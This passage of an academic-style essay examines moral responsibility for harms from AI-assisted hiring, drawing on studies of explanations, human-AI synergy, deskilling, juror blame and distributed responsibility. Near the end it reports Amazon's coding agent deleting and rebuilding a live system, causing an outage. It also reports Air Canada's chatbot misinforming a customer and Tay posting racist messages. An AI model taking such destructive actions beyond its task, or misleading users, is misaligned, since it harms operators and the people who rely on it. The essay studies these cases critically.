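Robbins also overstates how little people can do to check the "translation". Tests like the one with five extra years in April's file can show that an explanation is false, but not that it is complete, and he is right that the system might combine harmless-looking features into a stand-in for race that no one would recognise. So an explanation that mentions no suspicious factor is weak evidence that a ranking is fair. But one that does mention such a factor shows Herbert what to test, and if a test confirms it, he has a good reason to reject the recommendation. Explanations therefore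 have some ethical value, even if Herbert can never be sure that the other rankings are fair.

Robbins's argument also affects the calculation about disagreements, which depends on the system being right 90% of the time. Nobody can establish that figure if nobody can establish who the best candidate was. A company can measure whether the people it hired stayed and did well, but it will rarely learn how the people it rejected would have done. Without a reliable record, Herbert needs explanations more, but he also has a harder time telling whether they are helping.

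A plausible but false explanation may do more harm than no explanation. Without an explanation, Herbert has reason to question April's ranking. If the system gives a lack of experience as the reason when the real reason was her postcode, he may reasonably stop questioning it. Baum and colleagues rule this out in principle, because they require an explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation.

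A company can make Herbert formally responsible without meeting that requirement. His contract can say that the decision is his, and the company can require him to confirm on screen that he has considered the explanation before he clicks "reject". This gives him role responsibility, and a statute might make someone legally liable for the result. These arrangements make him easier to blame, but they don't put him in a position to know the grounds on which the system ranked April, so he is no more accountable for discriminating against her than before.

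### Meaningful human control

Another approach starts from control and asks less of the person at the screen. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical version of it from Fischer and Ravizza's account of reasons-responsiveness, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose it as a way to address all four gaps together. It applies to the whole arrangement of software, people and organisation, and it sets two conditions:

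- Tracking: the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the design, development or use knows enough about what the system can and can't do, and also understands that others may hold her responsible for what it does and is able to live up to that.

Tracking doesn't require values to be programmed into the machine, because the people in the system can respond to the relevant reasons, as when a manager catches a ranking that ignores merit. It doesn't always require a human in the loop either. A self-driving car on a dedicated lane with clear signs might remain under meaningful human control without supervision, because it is equipped to handle almost anything that can happen there.

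Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. It isn't sufficient because experts may understand a system's behaviour only when it is too late to prevent the harm, and because some gaps come from the way an organisation divides its work. It isn't necessary because a person can know that a system is opaque and be culpable for using it anyway, like the commander with the unpredictable weapon.

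Baum and colleagues are less optimistic about keeping anyone responsible for fully autonomous systems. They also start from the epistemic condition and make explanations central. But they consider this approach compatible with the one based on meaningful control, and suggest that giving reasons to a human in the loop may be one way to achieve such control. Knowledge and control overlap anyway, since tracing requires someone to know the system's limits.

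Herbert lacks a different kind of knowledge. The head of his department could satisfy tracing by knowing that the software is opaque and sometimes biased, even if she knew nothing about April. If she used it anyway and took no precautions, April could fittingly be angry with her for risking people's careers. But neither the department head nor Herbert could tell April why she lost the job. Meaningful human control might therefore make someone accountable to April even though no one is answerable for her particular rejection.

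Tracking also brings back some of the need for explanations. To show that the company's procedure responds to merit and not to race, somebody has to find out what affects the rankings. Watching how a car drives may be enough when it has a dedicated lane, but watching the results of hiring software is not enough, for the reason Robbins gives, so people have to examine the grounds for its rankings.

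### Decisions to keep from machines

In *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), Robbins objects that researchers on meaningful human control ask how to control a machine's output without first asking whether a machine should produce that kind of output at all. He thinks machines shouldn't evaluate, because nobody can measure how well they do it, they lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, and they would be in a position to change people's values. He also argues that we judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI can't supply, so we have no means of judging a machine's evaluations. Ranking April below other people for a management post is an evaluation.

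One could reply that the software might still rank people better than Herbert does. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, describes a similar dispute among lawyers over whether people have a right to a human decision. Those in favour argue that AI is too opaque to give the explanations people are owed, an argument Cox doubts. Opponents answer that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it.

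In hiring, the argument from better decisions is hard to make because nobody can easily show which decisions are better. But the same is true of Herbert's rankings, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer him. Robbins has to rely on the other difference, that people can ask Herbert for his considerations and argue with him about them. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because a prejudiced manager may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with his choice.

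If Herbert's company accepted Robbins's argument, it could still use software for tasks that someone can check, such as confirming that applicants hold the qualifications they list. Herbert would compare the candidates himself. He would then know why April ranked where she did about as well as managers ever know such things, but the company would miss any patterns that only the system could have detected.

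## What people do with AI advice, and whom they blame

Suppose Herbert's company keeps its ranking software and keeps Herbert in the loop. Baum and colleagues hope that he will catch the software's mistakes if he can see its reasons, and that the prospect of blame will make him careful. Researchers have tested parts of these claims about how people behave. They have also studied whom people blame when someone follows or overrides AI advice and harm results, though people may blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

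### Deciding with the software

Researchers usually compare a person who decides with AI advice against the person alone and the AI alone, and they call it synergy when the combination beats both. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 74 studies of tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code, and found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence produced synergy.

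Advice can still help people. As the earlier calculation showed, Herbert can do better with the software than without it and still do worse than the software would by itself. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice about tutoring, this result is common.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were right. Only 10 studies gave some participants this feedback. The table shows synergy with and without feedback, in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). A negative figure means that the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

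| Conditions | Number of results | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the figure for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. People who saw explanations but never learned whether the advice was right did worse than the better alternative, while those who also got feedback may have done better. This would make sense if people need to see some explanations fail before they know when to distrust one. But no study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The effects stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues controlled for the other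 features Vaccaro had considered, one at a time, but there were only 24 results.

Herbert gets explanations but almost no feedback, because he rarely learns how the people he rejected would have done. His situation is therefore most like that in the studies where people and AI did worst together. His company could still give him useful feedback without knowing who the best candidates were. It could ask him to practise on pairs of invented files that differ only in the applicant's race, so that any difference in ranking is a mistake. Afterwards, it could tell him which rankings were biased.

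Jessica Hullman and colleagues, whom Berger and colleagues cite, think researchers have been too pessimistic about people. In many experiments, even a rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information available, so a wrong answer isn't evidence of bias. This is a fair defence of the participants, but it shouldn't reassure April much, because Herbert often lacks the information he needs too.

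### When the advice is wrong

A measure of synergy combines two different failures. People can accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance). Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which someone follows a machine's advice despite having evidence against it, or stops looking for such evidence.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites studies of both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that physicians reading medical images changed correct diagnoses to match wrong suggestions from an AI. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw an AI's explanations sometimes accepted its suggestions blindly. However, a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025) found that under-reliance was more common overall. A company that worries only about managers who accept all AI advice may therefore overlook those who ignore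 good advice.

Some kinds of explanation seem to expose an AI's mistakes better than others. *AI Knows Best?* describes earlier experiments in which explanations misled people when the AI was wrong, if they were too complex or did not make the uncertainty clear. Causal explanations helped participants recognise that the AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question a decision when a written explanation conflicted with a visual one. But when the decision was right and only the explanation was flawed, most participants tried to make sense of the explanation and did not doubt the decision.

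Reconciling the two did no harm in those cases, because the decision was right. But the same habit could hurt April. If the software lists her postcode among its reasons, Herbert may think up an explanation for why a postcode could matter for a management job instead of suspecting bias.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from an earlier experiment. When researchers highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own way of deciding, people agreed with the AI more often but over-relied on it less often. This might work well for a user who reasons soundly, but in hiring it could hide what Herbert needs to see. In the bribe example, an explanation trimmed to match his thinking would leave out the one point on which he and the software disagreed.

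The results Vaccaro and colleagues published in 2024 can't show how people respond to the language models of 2026. A chatbot can defend a wrong ranking in fluent prose and answer each of Herbert's doubts, which may lead him to accept more advice, good or bad. It can also argue against the ranking if he asks. In most of the older experiments, people read an explanation but couldn't argue with it, so those experiments are weak evidence about which effect is stronger.

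Another idea is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. Herbert would then have a view of April that the software could not have influenced, and he would notice if the software's ranking differed from it. But he could still abandon his view when he saw the ranking, as the physicians abandoned their correct diagnoses.

### Unaided skill after working with AI

Herbert can't commit to a sensible judgment if he has lost the ability to make one. The most direct evidence on whether AI support weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

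Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

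This is a large drop in three months, but the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The patients may have differed, or detection may have been falling anyway. Once the software was in routine use, the patients doctors examined without it may also have been unusual.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that correlates with adenoma detection and needs no laboratory test.

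| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they were no better than at the start once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, such as age. Without that adjustment, they appeared to keep about half of the gain. The patients' median age rose from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last, and doctors find more polyps in older people. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

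The trial is evidence against a large and general loss of skill, but it can't rule out a loss close to the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall to roughly 23% to a rise to roughly 31%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors worked without the software while their centres still used it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had finished using it. Someone who usually has help may look less carefully when she doesn't, and recover once she knows the help is gone.

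Learning with AI from the start may work differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors trained with detection software to doctors trained without it, and concluded that training with the software improved the quality of doctors' later work. They studied only six doctors, so a single gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

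The software in the Norwegian trial was not scaffolding by Pea's definition, because it did not fade as the trainees improved, and they did no better without it than before. It also marks suspicious tissue without giving reasons. A program that gave reasons might teach a trainee something that a mark on the screen does not. Hiring is even less like these studies, because Herbert can't check a ranking the way a doctor can check the tissue that the software has marked.

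### The moral crumple zone

A loss of skill matters most when people suddenly have to take over from the machine. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the automation gave the pilots primary control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled because its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses. Neither could feel through his own controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose.

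American journalists focused on the pilots and wrote much less about the sensors, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash to show how the nearest human operator gets blamed when a system she barely controls fails. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because she protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

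Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no gauge for the water level they needed to know, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged-pipe problem that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline.

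Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of its operator. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* attributed the error to the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and that by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine had also failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the automation on Flight 447 worked as designed.

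The Herbert who relied on accredited software resembles the technicians in what he knew, but is otherwise closer to the pilots. Biased ranking software can work as specified, and a rejected applicant will learn which manager rejected her long before anyone audits the model.

Elish's examples show that a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. She writes about blame in the press and among the public, not legal liability. Whether that blame was misplaced also depends on what the operators deserved. She acknowledges that they made serious mistakes, and the pilots had enough information to recover, at least early on. It is reasonable to think that the operators deserved some blame, and that the engineers, managers and regulators who put them in that position also deserved blame but escaped it.

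The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is similar. Within days, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Video showed her looking down shortly before the car hit the pedestrian, so she may well have been careless. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver's carelessness would not excuse whoever decided to turn the braking off.

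### Blame for software that explains itself

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* argues that when a system explains its decisions afterwards, people might blame the system and overlook its developers. Such an explanation appears to give the system's reasons. On Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons he acted on, so people may blame a system that appears to have acted on bad ones. The explanation can also make the system seem more capable and its decisions more intentional, and people tend to blame capable, intentional agents more.

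A similar mistake could shift blame onto the person the system decided about. Some explanations describe what would have changed the result, which suggests that the result was up to her. If April learns from the software that two more years of experience would have put her on the shortlist, observers may think she should have applied later. Often people can't act on such information. For example, a loan applicant may learn that she doesn't own enough to borrow.

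Developers decide what the explanations contain, so they could encourage both mistakes on purpose. The paper therefore recommends systems that people can understand directly over opaque systems whose outputs are explained afterwards, and argues for binding regulation.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), by three of the same four authors, then tested part of the argument in three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, 209 Americans read that a company's AI system had rejected Taylor's application for a job as a software developer. Some read no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and others read that the system had rejected her because she is a woman. They then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved.

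The explanation about experience did not change how much participants blamed any party. The sexist explanation led them to blame the developer much more and the company somewhat more, but the system no more than before. The second study, with 406 participants, concerned a hospital system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. The results were similar, except that participants blamed the system slightly more when its explanation was sexist than when it was not. Across the three studies, how much participants blamed a machine depended most on whether they thought machines could be blamed at all.

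These results count against the prediction that explanations draw blame towards the system. They give some support to the hope that explanations help people identify the humans responsible, but only when the explanation is damning. Participants blamed developers no more when the explanation mentioned experience than when there was no explanation, so a developer whose system discriminates has a reason to prefer explanations that mention experience.

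The studies leave other parts of the 2022 argument untested. Participants did not rate how much they blamed Taylor, so the results can't show whether an explanation shifts blame onto the applicant. The explanation was also a single sentence, which is very different from a chatbot that discusses the decision at length and apologises for it. An earlier experiment that Lima and colleagues cite found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. The studies also didn't include anyone in Herbert's position, because the "user" was a whole company or hospital, so they can't show whether a manager who approved the rejection would have taken the blame for everyone else.

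### Mock jurors and the doctor who disagrees

In experiments with mock jurors, one person does stand between the AI's advice and the harm. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these figures for a case where she missed a brain bleed.

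| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Some of the extra blame in the last row may be deserved, even though the radiologist makes the same mistake every time. A radiologist whose software flags a bleed has had a warning, so she can't plead ignorance as easily as one who had none. How much the warning should count depends on how often the software raises false alarms. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

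That explanation fits the 33% figure less well, since in that case the radiologist agreed with the AI. If jurors learned that the AI's all-clear is rarely wrong, they had good reason to excuse her, because it was strong evidence that the scan was normal. They may have excused her for that reason rather than because they trusted the AI less.

Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient then came to harm. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would risk liability by following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United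 States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. The case concerned the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
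| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Different dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Every group rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, though two of the six differences could be due to chance. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, German doctors rated it as highly as the standard one. In all three groups, a doctor who followed nonstandard advice was rated about as highly as one who rejected it, so the scholars' worry seems exaggerated. But the differences are modest, and only 2,808 of the 4,961 participants completed the survey and passed the attention checks.

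Jurors may be right to treat agreement with the AI as a partial excuse. A doctor who checks with a reliable system has better grounds for her decision than one who doesn't, just as the accreditation gave Herbert grounds to trust the rankings. But the participants who rated doctors weren't told how accurate the AI was, so they had no evidence for the trust they placed in it.

Blame also depends on whether a person examines the case before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

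This is the arrangement in which a person commits to an answer before seeing the advice. The experiment measured only how jurors judged it, not whether radiologists who work this way make fewer mistakes. The second radiologist also both formed her own view first and looked twice, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. A hospital could adopt the procedure purely as a legal defence, which would make the radiologist easier to excuse but no more likely to find the bleed.

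Jurors in these experiments were never asked to divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. The results show that advice changes how people judge the doctor, but they can't show that she takes blame that belongs to someone else, as Elish's idea requires.

They do raise a problem for the argument that expecting blame makes people decide carefully. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then go through follow-up tests they may not need. In a survey of 65 radiologists, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 32% said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. Only 6% said they looked less carefully after it reported a normal scan, but people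 with automation bias may not notice it.

The worry may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a chest X-ray tool in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were wary of contradicting the software at first but soon became comfortable with it. They had the patient's history and earlier images for comparison, which the software lacked.

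Herbert has less to reassure him. If he overrules the software and hires April, and she does badly, his employer can see from the record that the software ranked her last. If he follows the software and rejects her, his employer will probably never learn how well she would have done.

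## Dividing responsibility among users, organisations and developers

Herbert has more to fear from overruling the software than from following it, but he didn't create that incentive. His employer decided what to record and what to question him about, and the developer decided what data to train the software on and how to test it. Responsibility for April's rejection may be hard to divide among the three of them. The Blog of the APA (2023), published by the American Philosophical Association, warns that it is difficult to make a clear case for blaming any one party or for giving each a percentage of the responsibility. This is partly because people can be responsible together in several ways, few of which involve dividing responsibility into shares.

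### Separate, shared, collective and distributed responsibility

Sometimes each party has done something wrong. Suppose the developer hid test results that showed a bias, and Herbert ignored complaints about the software. Each is responsible for a separate failure, and the developer's dishonesty doesn't lessen Herbert's neglect.

People share responsibility when they act jointly. If Herbert and two colleagues discuss April and agree to reject her because she is a Black woman, each is responsible for the rejection, not just for their own vote, because they meant to bring it about together.

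Responsibility may also belong to an organisation. Philip Pettit and Christian List argue for this using cases where a group's judgment differs from that of most of its members. Suppose three managers at Herbert's company vote on two questions, and the company rejects an applicant if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Does the post require ten years' experience? | Does April have less than that? | Should the company reject her? |
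|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each question, so the company rejects April, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. It would be odd to ask Herbert to justify the rejection as his own judgment, but April can ask the company why it decides this way.

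Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, is more cautious. He thinks that talk of collective agency might make sense but that collective responsibility is far more controversial, and that an organisation's responsibility can always be traced to human beings. But the person who chose the company's voting rule may have chosen it sensibly, years ago, and since retired. The company can still change the rule, pay April and apologise, so there is a practical reason to assign it these duties even if it is not an agent in its own right.

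Finally, a network of people can cause harm even when none of them seems to have done anything wrong. A data supplier sells accurate records of past hiring decisions, an engineer picks the model that predicts them best, a buyer at Herbert's company chooses an accredited product, and Herbert follows its advice, so that together they discriminate against April. Coeckelbergh quotes Taddeo and Floridi, who say of such cases that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility". Coeckelbergh considers this a good answer in theory but points out that it doesn't settle how to distribute the responsibility in practice.

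In *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, Strasser (2021) asks whether artificial agents should bear some of the responsibility. If they can't bear any, as seems likely for now, the humans and their organisations must bear all of it.

### Many hands and many things

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that nobody seems responsible for the outcome. Outsiders may be unable to find out who did what, and even when they can, they may find that nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame for the result.

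Coeckelbergh concentrates on the first part and gives several reasons why it is hard with AI. The parties may have an interest in misrepresenting what they did. They may also contribute years apart and in different ways. Some supply data, others collect, process or sell it, and others write code that later teams reuse without fully understanding it. A developer may build face recognition for hospitals and later find that the police use it for surveillance.

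The parties can also contribute unequally, and people can disagree about who contributed more. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that began to post racist and misogynistic messages after talking to users. One analysis put most of the responsibility on the people who designed and released it. Coeckelbergh doubts that the users who taught it to say such things were much less responsible.

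He adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands. A plane or a hiring system has many components from different makers, and the fault may lie in how they interact. Investigators of the Lion Air crash in 2018, for example, had to consider a faulty sensor as well as the software that acted on its readings. In hiring, a program that scans CVs might misread the dates that foreign employers use, and the ranking software might then treat April's years abroad as a gap in her career. Each product might pass its own tests, so somebody would have to be responsible for testing them together, which neither supplier would necessarily think to do.

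*The accountability vacuum*, an essay by Medsker and Virmani (2026), describes a case in which an organisation's rules left a gap of this kind. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called it "user error" because an engineer had overly broad permissions. Medsker and Virmani object that nobody could have stepped in before the damage was done. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but it had written the rule for human engineers and never extended it to AI agents. Amazon clearly should have noticed this omission, though it is hard to say which individual there should have.

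Better records would help with the first part of the problem. Medsker and Virmani recommend that systems write unalterable logs as they act, because a system can make up an explanation afterwards. Such logs might show April exactly how the network produced her rejection. But if everyone in the network had acted reasonably, there would still be no one to blame.

### A measure of causal responsibility

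Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) proposed a way to measure how much an outcome depends on one party's act. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this party's act alone decided the outcome. The party's degree of causal responsibility is then

1/(*k* + 1)

An act that already decides the outcome has *k* = 0 and a degree of 1. If no set of changes would make the act decide the outcome, the degree is 0.

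Suppose a panel of three managers decides by simple majority and rejects April by three votes to none. Herbert's vote didn't decide the outcome, because April would still have lost by two to one if he had voted for her. But if one colleague had voted for her, Herbert's vote would have been decisive. So *k* is 1, and each manager's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the vote is two to one, either manager in the majority could have saved April by switching, so each has a degree of 1, and the manager who voted for her has a degree of 0.

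| Size of panel | Votes to reject April | *k* | Degree of each who voted to reject | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 5 | 1/6 | About 1.8 |

The degrees don't add up to 1, so they aren't shares of a total. This is even clearer when people act one after another. Suppose the software would have recommended April if the developer had used balanced data, and Herbert would have accepted that recommendation. Then the developer's choice of data, the software's ranking and Herbert's click each have a degree of 1, since changing any one of them would have saved her.

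The degrees don't measure blame either. Three bigots who vote unanimously against April each have a degree of 1/2, while a conscientious manager who was misled by the software and votes against her in a two-to-one decision has a degree of 1. If the bigots invited eight more bigots to join the panel, each one's degree would fall to 1/6, but the original three would be no less blameworthy.

Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have given what he believed before he acted. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. In the causal sense, the man who has it is fully responsible for the death and the others aren't responsible at all. But nobody knows who has it, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Herbert thought there was a 1% chance that a ranking was discriminatory, and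 his approval would decide the matter, his degree of blame for discriminating would be about 0.01.

This accounts for what people know but leaves out much of what matters to April. A manager who believes a ranking is probably fair because he looked into it gets the same figure as one who believes it because he didn't want to check. The figure also doesn't depend on whether the manager hoped to get rid of her.

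In *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Coeckelbergh (2021) instead thinks that degrees of causal responsibility depend on how much a person contributed and how directly, so a programmer who did more of the work bears more causal responsibility. But he says it isn't clear how such degrees translate into moral responsibility. The formula is most useful to an investigator who wants to know where a change would have prevented the harm. A company that found each member of a unanimous panel had a degree of 1/6 would learn that persuading one manager to object would not have been enough to prevent it.

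### The software as part of Herbert

So far Herbert and the software have counted as two contributors. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, explore the idea that a person and an AI tool can form a single agent. An AI-extender is a device that performs part of its user's own thinking. One of their examples is a taxi driver who has become very good at getting around the city by always using a navigation app, but would have almost no sense of direction without it. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a device E, and A+E for a group of two agents who act together. The device in A[E] isn't autonomous, so the person has nobody to share responsibility with.

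An extender can make someone responsible when they otherwise wouldn't be. Riku wants to be considerate but can't read other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that recognises emotions in faces and voices would let him take people's feelings into account. Telakivi and colleagues say he would then be responsible for how he treats people in situations where he wasn't before.

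An extender can also do the opposite. Reko has a busy job and children to drive to their hobbies, so he gets an app that plans his day. After a while the app in effect makes his decisions, and he no longer has full control of his choices.

Telakivi and colleagues note that they treat the two men differently. They count the helmet as part of what makes Riku an agent, but they are inclined to see Reko's app as something outside him that hinders him. They defend this by arguing that the parts of an agent are whatever gives it the capacities of an agent, so two devices that play similar roles in someone's thinking can still differ in whether they belong to the agent.

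This is reasonable for Riku and Reko, but a manager could easily abuse it. Herbert could count the software as part of his own judgment when it picked a good candidate, and as an outside influence when it picked a bad one. To prevent this, he would have to say before the results came in whether he could control and question what the software did.

The idea of a single extended agent fits hiring software poorly. Riku's helmet serves an aim of his own, and he can take it off. Herbert's employer chose the ranking software and decided what it was for, and the developer can change it overnight without asking Herbert. If the software were part of Herbert, its bias would be part of him too, and his ignorance of it would excuse him only in the odd sense that he didn't know his own mind. An app that Herbert had chosen himself, to help him read CVs in a language he knows badly, would more naturally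 count as an extension of his abilities.

Even when a device extends a person, other people can be responsible for it. Telakivi and colleagues say that the designer may be responsible if something goes wrong, and that much depends on whether the user chose the device knowing the risks. As more of life depends on such devices, fewer people will have a real choice about using them.

### The three kinds of responsibility, party by party

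The table applies the three structures that Rohlfing and colleagues propose to April's rejection, assuming that Herbert isn't prejudiced and relied on accredited software.

| Party | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert | How he habitually works, such as whether he reads the files | Why he relied on the ranking, but not why it put April last | For any carelessness towards April, but not for discrimination he couldn't detect |
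| Employer | Its lasting policies, if these count as commitments | Why it bought this system and how it checks the results | Doubtful for the company, possible for individual managers |
| Developer | Its lasting priorities, such as speed over testing | Why it chose this data and these tests | Doubtful for the company, possible for staff who ignored warnings |
| System | Tendencies that recur, though without evidence of cares | It can state reasons, but they may not be the real ones | No good evidence of regard for April |

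The table raises a difficulty about companies, because accountability in Shoemaker's sense requires empathy and a company has no feelings. A company can weigh the savings from a hiring system against the risk of a lawsuit, so it makes sense to ask why it took the risk. But it is hard to see how it could appreciate what the rejection was like for April. On this theory, Herbert's employer seems rather like a psychopath, who may be answerable to some extent but isn't accountable.

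April can be angry with the people who run the company if any of them were careless. But when harm comes from a network of reasonable decisions, there may be no such person. The company might then owe her an answer even though nobody would be a fitting target of her anger. A defender of corporate accountability could reply that a company shows regard through its procedures, for example by making managers consider how a rejection will harm the applicant. That is close to one of Shoemaker's two forms of empathy, seeing what matters to someone else as a reason, but it lacks the feeling that the other form requires.

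Companies have occasionally tried to shift responsibility to the AI system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case brought by Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved passengers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that his case was unusually easy because the harm was small and definite and a single false statement caused it. April, by contrast, would have to show why a ranking came out as it did.

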